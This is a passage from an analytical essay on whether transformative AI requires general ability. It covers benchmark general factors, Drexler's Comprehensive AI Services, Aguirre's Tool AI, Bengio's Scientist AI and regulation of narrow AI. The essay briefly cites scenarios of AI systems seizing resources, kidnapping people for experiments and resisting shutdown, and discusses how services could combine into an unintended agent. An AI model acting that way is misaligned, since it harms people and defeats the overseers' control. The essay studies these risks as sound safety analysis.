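| Weather | Records of the atmosphere | Wait and see | The starting conditions |

Checkable answers help in all five cases, so they don't distinguish the groups. They let developers train a system, general or specialised, by rewarding success. In fact, the result of a chess game is easier to check than an ordinary written proof.

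The form of the data better explains where specialised systems have an advantage. People write about programming and mathematics in the same languages they use for everything else, so a language model learns a good deal about both from general text. Measurements of air pressure and the positions of atoms come in other forms, and designers of a specialised system can build a network around them, as DeepMind did for AlphaFold. This advantage could shrink if developers train general models on more kinds of data.

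The last column matters most for the route claim. A protein-folding program performs the same operation on each new protein, and a forecasting program does the same with each day's weather, so developers can refine one method and use it for every case. But a good programming contest requires a new algorithm each time, even though the instructions and scoring stay the same. The general models win where the required method keeps changing, roughly as defenders of the route claim would predict.

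The evidence for that prediction is only modest, because there are just five cases and the groups may differ in other ways. None of the tasks is diverse in Barnett and Gillen's sense, with obstacles from law, engineering and negotiation in one project. The contests are a better test of whether general training makes a system worse at a single task, as it would if negative transfer were severe. Any such loss has been too small to stop the best current models from winning.

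### Did the general systems win because they cost more?

A general model's win over a specialised one doesn't show that building a general model was the more efficient approach. The largest AI companies put most of their money and computing power into general models, and few specialised models have had comparable resources. In the clearest comparison, o3 beat o1-ioi but had much more training. OpenAI did not build a new contest specialist with as much training as o3, so nobody knows what one would have scored.

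Specialised models do better in comparisons that hold the starting model fixed. Extra training and a contest strategy made o1 much better at programming, and specialisation more than doubled the score of NVIDIA's Nano. For someone who only wants to solve contest problems, specialising an existing general model can be an excellent use of money. But Ficek and colleagues started with models that already had broad training, and trained them on solutions written by other general models. Building the specialist from nothing would have cost far more, because someone else had already paid for that general ability.

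The price of using a system can also mislead. NVIDIA's run at the mathematical olympiad scored 30 points and took about 4,800 chip-hours, though it found the proofs it submitted within the first 1,464. In Cline's unofficial test, DeepSeek V4 Flash got the same score for 12 cents. At a dollar per chip-hour, the specialised run would have been about 40,000 times as expensive. But the 12 cents is only what the provider charged for the answers, while the cost of training DeepSeek's model is spread over all its users. NVIDIA's team was also using a lot of computation to get more out of a weaker model.

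A fair test would give two teams the same total budget, counting everything they used, including solutions from other models. One team would train a system only on programming, and the other would train a general model. The programming team might struggle to spend all its money usefully. NVIDIA gathered 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and online sites, but only 3,219 passed its checks for training by trial and error. Most of Nano's gain from the worked solutions came during its first pass through them, and the gain had begun to level off by the third. New problems or better methods might make further training on programming useful, as self-play did for chess. Otherwise, a developer with more computing power than it can use on one field has a reason to train on others too, even if it only cares about that one.

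## Do AI abilities rise together, or can one be built without the others?

Training a system on many fields might give it one broad ability or many separate skills. The difference matters for the route claim. If there is one broad ability, a developer who makes a system better at research also makes it better at persuasion and hacking, even if the developer doesn't want that. If the skills are separate, developers have to train each one, and they can leave out those they consider dangerous. In the earlier cost example, each new kind of obstacle would then cost much closer to 1 than to 0.1, and most of the saving from general ability would disappear.

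Language models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how the same models ranked on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

### One score from many tests

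Four imaginary models show how researchers turn scores like these into a single number.

| Model | Year | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between coding and law is 0.88. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Here that is the average of the two scores, which is 35 for A and B and 75 for C and D. The averages account for $(1+0.88)/2$, or 94%, of the variation, and each is within 5 points of the model's actual scores. Factor analysis is a similar method, but it is meant to explain only the variation the tests have in common.

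Real data are messier, because few models take all the same tests and old tests become too easy to separate new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with a method from education, where students may sit exams of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

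$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores alone, then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML but only 48% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score implies a capability of 150, and the ARC-AGI score implies 145. The value with the smallest total squared error is about 145.6, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure, because ARC-AGI scores change faster with capability and so give a more precise estimate of it. The formula then predicts about 50%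 on WeirdML, well below the model's score of 59%. One number would describe models badly if mismatches like this were common, but Epoch finds that it describes most models well.

### How much does one factor explain?

A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's test scores, and usually for a larger share in language models. In an early study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues instead found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). But they had only 29 models, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, and the three factors were correlated with one another.

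In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variation, although they needed a second, weaker factor to fit the data well. They call what the models have achievement rather than intelligence, because the scores seem mostly to reflect acquired knowledge. A model could do well on all the tests because it had learned the material for each one.

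Later studies found even stronger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, cites another study that found a figure of around 80%. The lowest recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses the data behind the ECI.

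| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

Some of the spread probably comes from the choice of tests. Krakauer's five tests cover general knowledge, science, programming and two kinds of mathematics, all with short questions and definite answers. Epoch's collection also includes video, operating a computer and a game about building factories. With more varied tests, a single number can leave more of the variation in scores unexplained.

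In a small study, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried to find out what the shared ability might be. They guessed that long tasks depend on simpler abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote short tests for these and compared the results with SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. A simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

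If adaptability underlies software engineering, that supports the route claim. But a correlation of 0.95 is weak evidence if it comes from only a handful of models. With five models, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to above 0.99, and with twenty it would run from 0.88 to 0.98. The 0.95 is also the highest of several correlations, so it is probably partly luck. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, report large error bars on their predictions and want to test more models.

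### One ability or many purchases?

The imaginary models show why correlations can't settle whether one ability can be built without the others. Across all four models, coding and law rise together. But in each year's pair, the model that is better at coding is worse at law. The overall correlation comes entirely from newer models being better at both, which would also happen if developers worked on coding and law separately and kept funding both.

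Real benchmarks have the same problem. As Epoch points out, some cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer tried to correct for this by comparing each model's performance with what its release date would predict. The share explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so release dates don't fully explain the pattern. Budgets could also contribute, because models released in the same month still differ in how much their developers spent, and a developer with more money can improve every skill. Most developers also train on much the same internet text and aim for the same well-known benchmarks.

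Krakauer sees signs of specialisation once he removes the general factor, because seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is a mathematical consequence of removing the factor. If we subtract a model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. That alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25, whatever the abilities are like. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science are still positively correlated, as are school arithmetic and short programming tasks, while arithmetic and graduate-level science are negatively correlated.

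These findings also call for caution because the studies leave out most specialised systems. If we add a fifth model to the table, a coding specialist that scores 95 on coding and 0 on law, the correlation drops from 0.88 to −0.07. Stockfish and AlphaFold are also specialists, but they can't be tested on language benchmarks, so they aren't in the data. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. The strong general factor was therefore found among models whose developers wanted them to do many things. It doesn't show that a developer who wanted only one skill would have to build the others.

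Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it was superhuman at Go and useless at everything else. Early language models fit the deep world. They were trained only to predict ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. This is evidence for a shared ability because nobody had carefully chosen the text to suit each task.

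### Changing one ability at a time

An experiment that changes one ability and measures the rest would be more informative than any correlation. For example, researchers could give one of two copies of a model extra reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on mathematics alone. If that copy also improved at law and visual puzzles, the skills would have to share something. Researchers could also train two models from scratch on the same text, with all virology removed for one of them. If that model did worse only on virology, developers could leave the subject out with little effect on a model's other abilities.

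Neither result would be easy to interpret. Training on mathematics might teach a model to check its work, which helps on any test with definite answers but perhaps not in a negotiation. And a model that has never seen virology may still be able to learn part of it from a textbook, if it reasons well. Barnett and Gillen expect any system that does hard research to learn this way during a task. So removing a body of knowledge could make a model safer to release without showing that general ability can be separated into parts.

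The closest thing to such an experiment in the benchmark data is the difference between companies' priorities. Besides the general factor, Epoch found a weaker second one that separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from the 3.5, 3.7 and 4 generations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding, and the models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch says the second factor is barely distinguishable from noise.

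Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. In an example from *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. By this measure, Claude models have been better at software engineering than their overall scores suggest, and worse at mathematics. But *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the gap in mathematics was within 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which is small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Either coding skill carries over to mathematics or Anthropic began to put more work into mathematics, and the scores can't show which.

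Developers' spending may be better evidence of whether AI abilities rise together than their models' test scores. Developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if training in one field reliably improved all the others. Still, the specialised training could also be helping their models improve a lot in other fields.

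### Strange intelligence

Epoch AI suggests testing this further by finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether it follows the general factor. Outsiders don't know what developers have trained for, but Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people and giving them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's overall result had a correlation of 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, which is strong support for the general factor. But one part of the tests, a set of picture puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09.

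Pictures also caused trouble in another of the tests, where the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes. It gets a full record of its earlier moves, so it doesn't have to remember them, but it must work out from the record which boxes are still worth opening. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also got a text description, though the text added no new information. People did about equally well either way. Similarly, on ordinary benchmarks, most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale of capability can produce both results. In Epoch's formula, for example, whoever has the higher capability also has the higher expected score on every benchmark.

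Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude that ranking minds on a single scale is a mistake. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at goals across environments, but they think nobody has a principled way to decide how much each goal or environment should count. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional errors that few humans would make. So a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general ability, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. Nor does an excellent IQ test score prove that a system has it.

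Their objection about weighting applies whenever two systems have different strengths. Suppose one scores 80 on coding and 40 on vision, and another scores 50 and 60. If the two skills count equally, the first is ahead by 60 to 55. If vision counts three times as much as coding, the second is ahead by 57.5 to 50. But a system that scored 85 and 65 would beat both under any weighting, and the strong correlations among language models suggest that new generations often surpass old ones in this way.

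As models improve, what is hard for them may also become more similar to what is hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues tested whether the conditions that were hard for people were also hard for models. Eight of the ten models showed no such relationship or a reversed one. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human pattern about as closely as people matched one another. This is only weak evidence, because the study covered just ten models and three kinds of test.

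Uneven abilities are only limited reassurance about catastrophe. A system that is bad at picture puzzles could still be very good at hacking, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that we may fail to recognise a highly intelligent system because its pattern of abilities is unfamiliar. Their argument that abilities are uneven is a stronger objection to forecasts that AI must become roughly human in every respect before it becomes superhuman in any.

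### All or nothing, or a continuum

Some people who expect catastrophe think that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an online essay, argues for this view. If general intelligence is indivisible, nobody can build an AI that can design nanotechnology but can't deceive people, any more than they can build one that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

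The essay's main analogy is with computers. A system of rules for manipulating data either can carry out any computation or can't, and the ones that can are very simple. General intelligence might have a similar threshold. An agent in the real world has to deal with chemistry, markets and politics, which follow different rules, and it can't know in advance what it will have to understand next, so it needs to be able to model anything. On this view, the language models the essay discusses had only an enormous stock of ready-made procedures. Asked to add 3 to a made-up variable that equals −1, such a model correctly answers 2, but only because it already has a slot for variables and a procedure for sums.

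Like Hassabis's comparison of brains to Turing machines, the analogy ignores how quickly a system can learn, which can vary by degrees. The essay also makes its claim hard to test by allowing that a general core might at first be weak, rarely used and often overridden by habits. A system with such a core would then look much like one without it, so a gradual rise in scores is no evidence against the claim. Both sides could have predicted the scores on Krakauer's general scale, where the best model scores 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86.

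Ngo argued in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky that memorising patterns and general intelligence are two ends of a continuum. To memorise more patterns, he said, a system has to start using abstractions and inferring some parts of a pattern from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world. Ngo admitted that he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models succeed. Yudkowsky replied that even if Ngo was right, it wouldn't follow that systems like GPT could keep learning deeper patterns until they matched people, since earlier kinds of network had also learned shallow patterns and then got stuck.

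They also disagreed about the best example of an apparent jump in ability, the one from chimpanzees to humans. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and Ngo thought the two species separated too recently for evolution to have produced a fundamentally new way of thinking. He suggested that chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence, but that nothing directed it towards technology because they had no culture that accumulated knowledge. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he didn't expect them to make the same jump.

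A continuum could still produce sudden changes in what systems can do. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the exchange, pointed out that a lower error rate at each step could disproportionately improve long chains of reasoning. If a project takes 1,000 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it will finish more than a third of the time. Someone who saw only the finished projects might think the system had acquired a new kind of intelligence.

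The two views differ most over what developers can control. If Ngo is right about chimpanzees, a mind's skills depend heavily on what its environment rewards, as well as on its intelligence. Developers might then be able to train a system that is excellent at science and mediocre at deceiving people, at least for a while. If general intelligence is all or nothing, a system that can do original science already has what it needs to learn deception, and leaving deception out of its training would only delay that learning.

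## Could specialised systems working together replace a general one?

Even if nobody can build a general system without the dangerous skills, developers might avoid building one by dividing a hard project among specialised systems, much as a hospital divides its work among specialists. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out a detailed plan of this kind, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

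### How services could cover every task

A service in this plan is a job with limits on its scope, time and resources. In Drexler's standard example, a translation system takes in one text, puts out another and stops. Translating well may require a lot of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but the system applies it only to the text it is given. Gaining resources or resisting shutdown would make the system slower and more expensive without improving the translation, so training it for quality and efficiency would discourage both behaviours.

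No fixed set of services covers every task, so Drexler's plan includes services that develop new ones. He breaks development into parts, such as interpreting what a person wants, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, testing them and monitoring the finished system. A separate system could do each part, and none would need a goal broader than its own job. Developers already separate learning from use. For example, they train a translation system in a data centre, and the copy that customers use doesn't have to keep learning. When a CAIS project needed a new skill, it would order a new service, whereas Barnett and Gillen expect a single system to teach itself what it lacks. If this worked well, a new specialised solution would cost much less than in the earlier example, though someone would first have to pay for the services that build it.

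### A cancer drug, stage by stage

Drexler tests the plan on cancer research, in reply to a paper by Soares which warns that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler says biomedical research consists of many different jobs, and he finds it hard to see how developers would come to train one system on all of them as a single task. He lists roles for researchers, project managers, reviewers, physicians, patients and regulators, and expects AI to automate much of the technical and managerial work while people keep oversight.

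He doesn't follow one drug from start to finish, but existing tools make it easy to fill in the stages. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, described several in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. Some design molecules, some predict whether a compound will be toxic by comparing it with libraries of known ones, and some read medical images. A project might look like this:

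| Stage | Specialised system | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to attack | Model of tumour biology | Research director |
| Find the protein's shape | AlphaFold or a similar program | Biologists |
| Design a molecule that blocks it | Drug-design model | Chemists |
| Predict side effects | Toxicity model | Toxicologists |
| Test in cells and animals | Laboratory robots and analysis software | Research director and ethics board |
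| Test in patients | Trial planner and scan reader | Physicians, patients and regulators |

Suppose that the drug shrinks tumours in most patients but does nothing for a third of them, because they take heartburn medicine that reduces stomach acid, and the pill needs that acid to dissolve properly. Some real cancer pills have this problem. Every system in the table has done its job. The molecule blocks the protein, the toxicity model was right, and the scan reader correctly reports that some tumours haven't shrunk, but finding the cause isn't part of any one system's task.

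Once somebody has worked out what is wrong, CAIS has a good answer. Drexler suggests representing each task and each service as a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar ones point in similar directions. A coordinator then looks for the service closest to the task $t$. One common measure of closeness is

$$\cos(t,s)=\frac{t\cdot s}{|t|\,|s|},$$

which is 1 when the task and the service $s$ point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Real systems use hundreds of numbers or more, but two will do here, one for chemistry and one for patient data. If the request to redesign the pill is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, it scores 0.8 against a drug-design service at $(1,\,0)$, 0.6 against a trial-analysis service at $(0,\,1)$, and 0.96 against a pill-formulation service at $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The coordinator picks the last one.

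If nobody has built a formulation service and 0.8 is too poor a match, the request goes to a service that trains new systems, which takes longer because it needs data and computing power. If that fails, the request goes to a still broader and slower service that does AI research. Searching for a match is fast even with a very large catalogue. Drexler cites a 2017 method that finds the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds.

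This process starts with a request that specifies what is needed. In the trial, all anyone knows at first is that a third of the patients aren't responding. Their tumours may be resistant, the dose may be too low, or they may have forgotten to take their pills. Somebody has to think of heartburn medicine, check the patients' other prescriptions and connect these with the chemistry of the pill. An experienced pharmacologist could do this because the problem is known. If the problem were new, the person or system diagnosing it would need to know something about all the stages.

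### Does the coordinator have to be general?

The most serious objection to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative to general ability is that coordinating specialised systems may require general ability. Drexler replies that coordination is itself a service. A general agent would also have to choose among its skills and combine them, so calling it one agent doesn't remove this work. He expects high-level services to delegate most of what they do to narrower ones.

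He is right that the work has to happen somewhere, but that doesn't make the coordinator a specialised system. If it can diagnose unforeseen failures involving chemistry, medicine and patients' habits, it has general ability, even though its job is only to coordinate. Drexler doesn't really deny this. He says the C in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence), and he counts a complete set of services as a form of general intelligence. But he disputes that general ability has to belong to a single agent with broad goals of its own. His coordinator would work on the project it was given, while independent systems criticised its proposals and people chose among them.

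CAIS is a much better reply to the third step of the argument for catastrophe, about goal-directedness, than to the route claim. Even on goal-directedness, Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he warns that interacting services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. A complete set of services would also include building dangerous agents, and he thinks people will probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it.

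Language models have weakened Drexler's case for specialised systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of his report, he writes that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single general technology translates, answers medical questions and writes code. He had argued that building every ability into one agent would be more complicated than providing each separately, and he accepts that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also thinks general agents may be easier to develop than he had believed.

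Drexler still knows of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a team of systems with focused tasks. He points out that people can easily adapt a general model to a narrow job, and that doing so often makes it cheaper and more reliable. But such a team would consist largely of general models with limited jobs. Limiting their jobs could make the models safer if the limits hold, but each might still have the skills to do much more than its job.

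### How much time do people cost?

If people make the decisions between stages, they may slow everything down, though how much this matters in practice depends on what else the project has to wait for. Barnett and Gillen's calculation about research speed makes the delay look like a decisive objection to using specialised systems, because people can do no more than a thirtieth of the work if research is to go thirty times faster.

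Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are spent on clinical trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years. If people made 20 decisions along the way and took a week over each, that would add about five months, or 6%, so giving all the decisions to a general agent would save very little time. But if machines could finish a software project in two weeks, the same 20 decisions would extend it to 22 weeks.

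Javorsky's account of medicine fits the first case. She thinks a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle to progress against cancer, because there are already more scientists than laboratories and budgets can support. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. This gives her view some support, but having more published knowledge isn't the same as being able to choose the right experiment. A system with better judgement might get more out of each laboratory and need fewer trials, so the six years in the example might not be fixed.

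Drexler also thinks people can guide research without taking part in every step. They can let basic work on algorithms run quickly and focus on products that affect the world. He adds that oversight is part of the task in medicine, because laws and ethical rules require it whether or not it saves time. A general agent would also have to wait for regulators.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

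In this debate, a tool gives advice or an answer for a person to act on, while an agent acts by itself. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. Having a person approve every move is slow and expensive, and in some jobs, such as driving, advice comes too late to be useful. He also argued that agents can become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to spend its computing time can learn more than one that has those choices made for it.

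Drexler accepts the economic argument for what he calls tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or making a trade within a fraction of a second, but not for strategy, where quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can even approve fast reactions in advance. For example, the nuclear strategy that the United States has revised over decades includes swift retaliation.

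*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes a 1998 chess tournament, organised by Garry Kasparov, in which each player had a computer. The computers calculated tactics while the people concentrated on strategy. Kasparov could only draw 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because he had lost his advantage in calculation. This division of work made sense while people were better at strategy, but the chess program Stockfish no longer needs human help with either. If AI also becomes better than people at business strategy, a person choosing among its options will mostly add delay and mistakes.

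The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects competition to have this effect. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he imagines a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. Her own system keeps giving good advice, but she understands less and less of how it gets results. Eventually her job is to click "yes, go ahead". Drexler predicts that senior people will want to keep their authority, and they may well keep it formally. But their approval amounts to control only if they can tell a bad proposal from a good one.

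Branwen's second argument is harder for Drexler to answer. Drexler's development services could choose their own training data and test designs on a computer, which would give them control over their learning but not over the outside world. This should work well for mathematics and much of programming, but less well for biology, where many of the most informative experiments use cells, animals or patients. A system that ran such experiments quickly enough to make a difference would have to act in the world, though a person could still set its budget and decide which kinds of experiment it may run.

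### Three proposals for safer AI

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with all three at or above the level of the most capable humans could replace people wholesale, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building one. He would allow "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three and people can control it. A superhuman chess program qualifies because it is narrow. He would allow general systems too, such as a knowledgeable chatbot that needs constant supervision. He hopes that people can combine tools into more sophisticated systems and still oversee the result. This raises Drexler's problem again, because a collection may have all three properties even if no part of it does.

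Javorsky says current progress in cancer medicine comes from scientists, mostly at start-ups and universities, who build models for particular problems and train them on carefully chosen data. She is sceptical that a giant model trained on everything would find a cure, because cancer varies between patients and even within one tumour, and because biology has no basic rules comparable to the laws of physics for a model to work from. However, each of the tools she describes handles only one stage, and people do the rest. Her argument is a good case for paying for those tools now, but it doesn't show that specialised systems could run the whole project, and she doesn't claim that it does. Besides better tools, she wants more research in biology and changes to the system that turns discoveries into treatments.

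She also puts investment in superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion for 2026, about 75 times the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since data centres serve many purposes and the institute is only one funder of cancer research. But her point about trade-offs holds if money is moving from biotechnology to general AI, and she notes that venture funding for new biotechnology ideas is at a ten-year low.

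Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants to build general AI that doesn't pursue goals. The "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 would have two parts. One would form theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system could have as much knowledge of the world as any agent, but it would not act to bring about outcomes of its own. In the cancer trial, it might estimate a 60% chance that heartburn medicine is to blame and suggest a blood test to check. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

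The Scientist AI proposal accepts the route claim and tries to make its consequences harmless. Of the three proposals, it would probably handle obstacles between stages best, since the system could understand the whole project. Its weak point is how people use it. Someone could ask the system which action would most likely make a company richer, carry out the answer, and ask again. If software does this automatically, the Scientist AI and the software together are an agent. The proposal therefore needs some control over who may connect the system to what, as well as a way to train a system that has no goals.

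### One small model and an argument from human experts

Two papers from 2026 defend specialisation more directly. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, by Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, takes its main term from a theory of autism in which some people concentrate their attention on a few interests. A monotropic model devotes all its capacity to one narrow field. They conjecture that, on a fixed budget, the number of fields a model covers multiplied by its reliability can't exceed some limit. A model at that limit could cover twice as many fields only if its reliability halved. The conjecture is unproven and, like Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources, is harder to defend for fields that share much of what a model has to learn.

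Leitão Filho and colleagues built Mini-Enedina, a tiny neural network that analyses how rotating shafts bend and wear out. It has 37.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, whereas large language models have billions or more. They trained it on 60,000 artificial problems, written in Portuguese and solved by conventional software, and tested it on 6,000 more. All its answers had the right structure and passed automatic checks on the numbers, but on the hardest problems it stopped in the right place only 85% of the time.

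The test shows that a very small model can learn one narrow job. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a general model on the same problems for comparison, so the test is weak evidence about general models. No engineer assessed the answers either. The researchers hoped that such a model would recognise questions outside its field, but Mini-Enedina answers those with repetitive nonsense, which is at least easier to spot than a confident error. For a larger system, they suggest using a general model to decide which specialist should handle each question, so their plan has a general coordinator too.

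Kilov argues on philosophical grounds, without building a system, that millions of separate specialist modules, an "archipelago of experts", would count as general intelligence. He says human expertise is narrow and we still call it intelligence. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. In one experiment, people read a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress from several directions at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming healthy tissue. Only 3 of 15 found the matching solution, which is to aim several weak beams at the tumour.

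This is good evidence that people transfer ideas less easily than we tend to think. But in another version of the experiment, researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone solved the problem. The people who failed without the hint had the knowledge they needed but didn't notice that it applied. An archipelago of specialised systems would need something to notice such connections, and Kilov doesn't explain what that would be. His evidence suggests that a system with all the necessary experts could still fail to solve a problem.

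### What companies have built

Companies have mostly merged their product lines into general models. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer immediately or reason at length. OpenAI sold separate models for the two modes until August, when it replaced them with GPT-5. DeepSeek combined its chat and reasoning models the same month. Alibaba, by contrast, had put both modes into its Qwen3 models in April but began training them separately in July because that gave better results.

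GPT-5 launched as a single product containing two separate models, a fast one and a slower reasoning one, with a router that chose between them for each question. This was a small version of Drexler's task matching. In September, OpenAI split off a coding version, GPT-5-Codex. All these models were general before OpenAI specialised them, so they give little support to the idea of building specialists from scratch.

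The companies have said little about what merging or splitting cost them. OpenAI charged developers the same price per word for GPT-5-Codex as for GPT-5, but we can't infer training costs from that. The best evidence on cost is still NVIDIA's small Nano model. It roughly matched a much larger model at programming contests and would be far cheaper to run, but it had broad training before NVIDIA specialised it.

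The market therefore favours general models that are then specialised. This is what one would expect if the route claim were true, but it could also be because people like having one assistant for everything, and a company that sells one has only one product to maintain. Aguirre adds that companies want systems that can replace workers entirely. None of this shows that a team of specialised systems would have done the work badly with the same investment.

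### Laws that exempt narrow AI

Aguirre wants governments to measure the computing power used for AI and set hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm the systems caused even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have safe harbours from this liability, and regulators would supervise specialised systems more lightly.

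How well a law limiting general agents would work depends on how much people lose by obeying it. Suppose a general agent would earn a company 100, while specialised tools and human coordination would earn it 90. The company gives up 10 by obeying, so if it has a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty of more than 20 is enough to deter it. If the tools would earn only 30, the company gives up 70 and the penalty has to exceed 140. The size of the loss also affects treaties, because a government that expects to lose a lot by holding back has more reason to cheat and to suspect others of cheating. It affects public support too. If specialised tools can produce cancer drugs nearly as fast as general agents, the limit would delay treatment only slightly, but if they can't, patients would wait longer.

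Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as narrow. If regulators assessed each system separately, they would exempt every service in the cancer project and might miss that the services together could run a company or a cyberattack. If they looked only at computing power, they would treat a huge protein model like a general agent of the same size. And if the cheapest way to build a good specialised tool is to train a general model further, banning general models would make the exempt tools more expensive. Aguirre partly avoids this problem because he would permit supervised general models that stay within the caps. Regulators would then have to keep people from adding autonomy to these models later, and adding it may take little more than a scaffold.

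## Why might a general ability serve goals nobody intended?

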